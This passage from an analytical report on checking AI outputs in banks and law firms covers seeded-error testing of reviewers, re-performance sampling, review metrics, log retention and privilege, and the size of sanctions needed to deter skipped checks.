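Reviewers may resist the protocol even where it works. The veterinary radiologists who judged first found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, although with so few people the difference could be chance. They also rated its effect on their speed at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for the other group, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study found the forcing designs more complex but weren't significantly less willing to use them.

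Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which steps work. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people considered the question about a failed step more helpful, although those who answered it accepted more faulty plans than those asked about assumptions. But a bank can't ignore what reviewers dislike, because those are probably the steps they will start doing mechanically first. If it has only about an hour per report, it should keep the tracing and the search for missing evidence rather than fit all five steps into half the time.

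## Testing and enforcing the check

The bank's protocol leaves a record of every step, but a reviewer who catches no errors could still complete the whole record. To learn whether her check works, the bank has to know which outputs were wrong. It can plant errors or have someone redo a sample of the work. Many firms have no such test. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026) reports a survey of 261 respondents, who were clients of the compliance consultancy or members of a professional society. Of their firms, 60% had continuous human review of AI outputs, but only 38% had a formal programme for testing those outputs. Even those programmes may test only the tool and not the people who check it.

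### Planting known errors

Airports have tested X-ray screeners in this way for more than 20 years. Software occasionally adds a false image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, a method known as threat image projection. If the screener raises the alarm, the software shows a message that the threat was false, and she then inspects the real bag. If she lets the bag through, the software shows her what she missed. Over several months the airport learns what share of the false threats she detects.

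Document review can be tested the same way with seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real work to measure the catch rate. Suppose the bank seeds one error in each of 40 reports and its reviewers find 24. Their catch rate is 60%, but luck has a large effect with so few errors, so the 95% interval runs from about 45% to 74%. With 100 seeded errors and the same catch rate, it would run from about 50% to 69%.

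In the same month, the reviewers find 30 real errors. If they catch 60% of real errors too, about 50 existed (30 ÷ 0.6) and 20 escaped. The ends of the interval give a range of 11 to 37 escaped errors. That range is wide, but without the seeded errors the bank would know only that its reviewers found 30, a number that goes up both when reviewers improve and when the tool gets worse.

The estimate assumes that seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. Seeded errors are probably easier to find, because people who invent mistakes tend to invent obvious ones, such as a changed digit. If reviewers caught only 40% of the real errors, then the 30 they found were out of 75, and they missed 45. Copying errors from past reports helps a little, but the bank only has the ones that somebody noticed.

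The seeded errors should also include omissions. The bank can create one by deleting accurate information from a draft, such as a conviction that the tool found. TechRadar's *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the regulatory information company Enhesa, suggests a kind that is harder to catch, in which an answer names the right law but leaves out an amendment or a second rule. Everything on the page is correct, so the answer passes review.

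Seeding too many errors changes what the bank is trying to measure, because people catch more errors when errors are common. The bank's better tool gets ten reports in 1,000 wrong. Forty seeded errors in one month would raise the share of wrong reports from 1% to 5%, while ten a month for four months would raise it only to 2%. Evans and colleagues spread out their added cancers for the same reason.

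A reviewer could also score 100% by rejecting every report. The bank therefore also needs to measure the share of correct reports that its reviewers accept, which Williams counts as another part of appropriate reliance.

Seeding also lets a firm give its reviewers immediate feedback, because the firm already knows the answer. Feedback combined with pay helped people reject wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's experiments.

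### Keeping planted errors out of released work

A seeded error that reaches a customer is a real error that the firm made on purpose. The safest design is to seed a copy of the draft and have the software block that copy from release. The reviewer works on the copy while the software keeps the original. When she signs, the software shows her the planted error and opens the original draft, which she still has to review because it may contain real mistakes.

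Someone outside the review team should keep a register of every seeded error. Before a batch is sent, that person checks that the software has withdrawn all the seeded copies. If the register lists 40 and only 39 have been withdrawn, the whole batch is held. Seeded copies in the archive should also be labeled, because a colleague could otherwise mistake one for the customer's real file.

Some work is unsuitable for seeding with deliberate errors. A system that sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy leaves no time to withdraw a seeded one, so a clinic should use invented patients in a separate test. A law firm can seed an internal memo but shouldn't seed a court filing an hour before the deadline.

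Reviewers should know that the programme exists, but not which reports contain planted errors. If managers use the first results to punish people, staff will warn each other about the errors, and the catch rate will rise without anyone checking better.

### Redoing a random sample

Seeded errors can test only for mistakes that somebody thought of, but re-performance can reveal others. The bank picks released reports at random and has each one prepared again from the file by someone who hasn't seen the AI's draft or the reviewer's reasons. A third person then judges the differences without knowing which version is which.

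Suppose the bank redoes 300 randomly chosen reports and finds no errors. If 1% of all its released reports were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n* when a random sample of *n* items contains no errors. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank would need a sample of 3,000 error-free reports.

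At the 1% limit, 120 of the 12,000 reports the bank produces each year could still contain errors. The person who redoes the work may also miss some errors. If she would notice only 90% of them, the limit rises to about 1.1%. The count also restarts with each new version of the tool, so if the vendor updates it halfway through, the limit for the new version is 2%, based on the 150 reports from after the update.

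At £900 each, 300 re-performances cost £270,000. Spread over a year, that is 25 a month for £22,500, about a tenth of what the bank spends on checking every report. This seems a reasonable price for finding out whether the checking works.

The sample also tests the assumption behind the seeded errors. If 20 of the month's 1,000 reports were released with an error, a sample of 300 should contain about six. Finding 15 instead suggests that about 50 errors escaped. The tool would then have made about 80 errors, and the reviewers, who caught 30, would have caught 38% of them, well below 60%. In that case, the seeded errors were too easy to catch, and the bank can replace them with copies of the 15 its reviewers missed.

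A low error rate describes the bank's process, which is what a rule-maker has to decide about, but it can't show that an individual report, such as the one on Larch Trading, is right.

### What routine measures can show

Firms already have plenty of numbers about review, but these tend to measure work done rather than errors caught. TechRadar's *The regulatory readiness problem hiding in plain sight*, written by an executive at a software vendor, observes that teams monitoring staff communications have typically counted alerts, completed reviews and closed investigations. The main figure in ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* (2026), from a vendor's survey of 270 chief financial officers, is that finance teams spend 26% of their week checking AI output. That figure doesn't show whether the teams are catching a great many errors or spending most of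 that time on correct work.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | That a review was too short to include opening the documents | That a longer review was any better |
| Edit rate | Which parts of the drafts reviewers change | Whether they fixed errors or only the wording |
| Override rate | How often reviewers reject the AI's conclusion | Whether the reviewer or the AI was right |
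| First-pass acceptance, the share approved without changes | That the tool or the reviewing has changed | Whether the tool is good or the reviewer lax |

People may override AI output for reasons other than an AI error. Help Net Security's *AI compliance issues hit 2 in 5 large companies* (2026) covers a survey of 5,000 employees, some of whom override AI output because their company set up the surrounding process badly. A reviewer might reject a report because it went to the wrong department.

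First-pass acceptance is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose two teams each accept 97% of outputs on first review. One team's tool is wrong 3% of the time, and its reviewers catch every error. The other team's tool is wrong 7.5% of the time, and its reviewers catch 40% of the errors. Both teams reject 30 outputs in every 1,000, but the second also accepts 45 that are wrong.

The bank can learn more from acceptance rates if its software assigns reports to reviewers at random. Everyone then sees roughly the same mix of good and bad drafts, so a better tool can't explain a difference between colleagues. If most reviewers accept 95% and one accepts 299 out of 300, she has rejected one report where her colleagues would have rejected about 15. A few seeded errors would show whether she is lax or they are all too strict.

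### Logs, prompts and client secrets

Investigating an old output requires knowing what went into it, so a useful log contains the prompt, the files supplied, the model's name and version, and the whole output, including any warnings. It also contains the reviewer's provisional view, the sources she opened, her changes and her reasons. In *Cork v Smith*, the program's warnings became known only through the chat log.

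Many firms couldn't produce such a record. In ACA Group's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that their oversight matched the risk of their AI use, but only 51% were confident that they could document it at short notice. TechRadar's article on regulatory readiness cites a vendor's finding that 55% of organisations had policies, training and review steps, but only 19% had the logging and related controls needed to prove what happened. Ethisphere (2026), which benchmarks corporate ethics programmes, advises firms to make human review "logged, sampled, and reportable".

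Complete logs also create a risk, because they record whatever users paste into their prompts. At the bank, this includes customers' statements and the reasons for suspecting those customers. At a law firm, it includes confidential advice to clients. According to *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026), the SRA wants client data kept secure, inaccessible to unauthorised outsiders and retained no longer than necessary. It also warns that putting case details into a public AI system could permanently waive legal privilege, the client's right to withhold legal advice from an opponent.

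A private system doesn't remove the difficulty. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) lists the tension between detailed audit trails and privilege among the risks identified by a think tank at the law firm. An inspector would like to see a note in which a reviewer doubts her client's case, but so would the other side. If reviewers fear disclosure, they will write blander notes.

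A workable compromise is to keep two records. The first is a short entry for every output, listing the reviewer, the date of review, the tool's version, the sources the reviewer opened and the decision. The second contains the full prompts and outputs. It stays in the client's own file, under that file's access limits, and the firm deletes it after a fixed period unless someone has complained or the output is part of a test sample. That period should reflect how long errors take to surface. The surveying firm's missed break clause did no harm until the tenant left after three years, by which time a log kept for only 12 months would have been deleted.

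### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose skipping a check saves £200, 5% of reports are wrong, and 10% of the errors eventually come to light. The chance that a skipped check ends in a discovered error is 0.05 × 0.10, or one in 200. A reviewer or firm that cares only about money will therefore skip the check unless the sanction exceeds:

**£200 ÷ (0.05 × 0.10) = £40,000**

This assumes that a reviewer who did the check is not sanctioned. If the regulator instead punishes every discovered error, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors will still be sanctioned for some of the 40% she misses. Checking then lowers her chance of a sanction from 0.5% to 0.2%, and the sanction has to exceed about £67,000 to make the check worthwhile. Punishing skipped checks deters more efficiently, but it requires evidence of who skipped one, which is another reason to keep logs.

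The fines in the best-known court cases are far below £40,000, at $5,000 in *Mata* and a total of $8,000 in *Withers*. The $110,204 bill in *Couvrette* would have been enough, but it was exceptional. Some penalties are not financial. Kumar lost his profession, which for most people is worth much more than £40,000, but only about a fifth of the American decisions involving lawyers carried a professional sanction.

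For court citations, though, the necessary sanction is much smaller. Suppose it costs £300 to look up the 20 cases in a brief, 22% of unchecked briefs contain a bad citation, and opponents or judges expose half of those. The sanction then has to exceed only about £2,700. On these figures the fine in *Mata* was large enough, yet lawyers have kept filing invented cases for three years. Some of them probably never made the calculation, or believed that their tool didn't invent cases. A bigger fine does little to deter a lawyer who believes that.

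Private files are different because hardly anyone looks at them. Financial regulators can impose large sanctions when they act. CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), a press release from a compliance software company, counts 96 enforcement actions against individuals in the first nine months of 2026, with penalties of about $59 million. That averages about $615,000 each, although a few large penalties may account for much of the total. The count also covers financial enforcement in general and doesn't separate out cases about AI checks. If the average is representative, enforcement in finance is weak because violations are unlikely to be discovered, not because the penalties are small.

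### Heavier penalties or more inspection

A regulator can raise the expected penalty for skipping a check by punishing more severely or inspecting more often. In theory, the combinations of severity and inspection rate in this table all deter equally well.

| Chance of discovering a skipped check | Sanction needed when skipping saves £200 |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | £40,000 |
| 2% | £10,000 |
| 5% | £4,000 |
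| 20% | £1,000 |

The main attraction of heavier penalties is that they cost the regulator little. But many individuals couldn't afford £40,000, and a tribunal may hesitate to ruin one person for something that most of her colleagues also did. Heavier penalties also discourage people from admitting mistakes. Several solicitors have reported themselves to the SRA over their use of AI, and fewer would do so if a report could end their career. If doubling the sanction leads people to hide errors and halves the chance of discovery, it deters nobody further. Research on crime also shows that the likelihood of getting caught generally deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

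More inspection does not always cost much. Suppose an inspector needs half an hour, at a cost of £50, to compare a log with the file and see whether the reviewer opened the sources. Inspecting 600 of the bank's 12,000 reports, or 5%, would cost £30,000 a year, compared with £540,000 for redoing them.

However, if inspectors read only logs, firms will give them good logs even when the checking is poor, because a reviewer can open every source and absorb nothing. Regulators should therefore also ask firms what share of errors seeded as a test their reviewers catch. Preferably, the regulator should supply the errors, because a firm that sets its own test can make it easy.

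For most regulated work, frequent inspections and moderate sanctions seem the better combination. The sanction should fall mainly on the firm, since it usually keeps the £200. The heaviest penalties make more sense for people who lie about a check or repeat the offence after a warning, as Kumar did.

### The survey linking skipped checks to fines

If skipping checks already led to fines, firms would have a reason to check without any new sanction. Compliance teams that skip checks on AI outputs are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to Hodge's November article, *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026). The figure almost certainly comes from Enhesa's *The state of AI in regulatory compliance: 2026 benchmark report*, which Wright (2026) had covered on 16 October in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for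 it*. EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026) gives the same comparison in nearly the same words.

Enhesa surveyed 273 senior people in compliance, risk, safety, legal and sustainability roles at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. Among teams that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the others. Overall, 40% of teams always or often acted on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review.

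The EHS Today headline that skipping review "results in" higher fines goes beyond the survey's evidence. The survey compares how many teams reported a fine, not how large the fines were, and it can't show that skipped checks caused them. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss filing deadlines, leading to fines unrelated to AI. Companies in heavily regulated industries may have both more fines and more guidance to get through. Some fines may have come before the team used AI. People who admit in an anonymous survey that they never check may also be more candid about their fines.

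Chance might also explain the result if few teams skip verification entirely. With 30 such teams, 37% would be 11 teams, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 54%. That whole interval is above 13%, so chance is a less serious worry than the other explanations unless the group was much smaller. Enhesa has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells regulatory information that competes with unchecked answers from general AI models.

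Even if verification caused the whole 24-percentage-point fall, from 37% to 13%, that wouldn't prove that checking is worth its cost. If the average fine were £100,000, verification would save each team £24,000 in expected fines, enough to pay for 120 of the bank's checks. Larger fines or harm to other people could easily justify more checks.

A company could learn more from its own work by taking reports for which the value of a check is uncertain, randomly assigning each to a full check or none, and redoing a sample from both groups. It should count the errors left in the reports rather than fines, because a fine may come years later and depends on whether a regulator looks.
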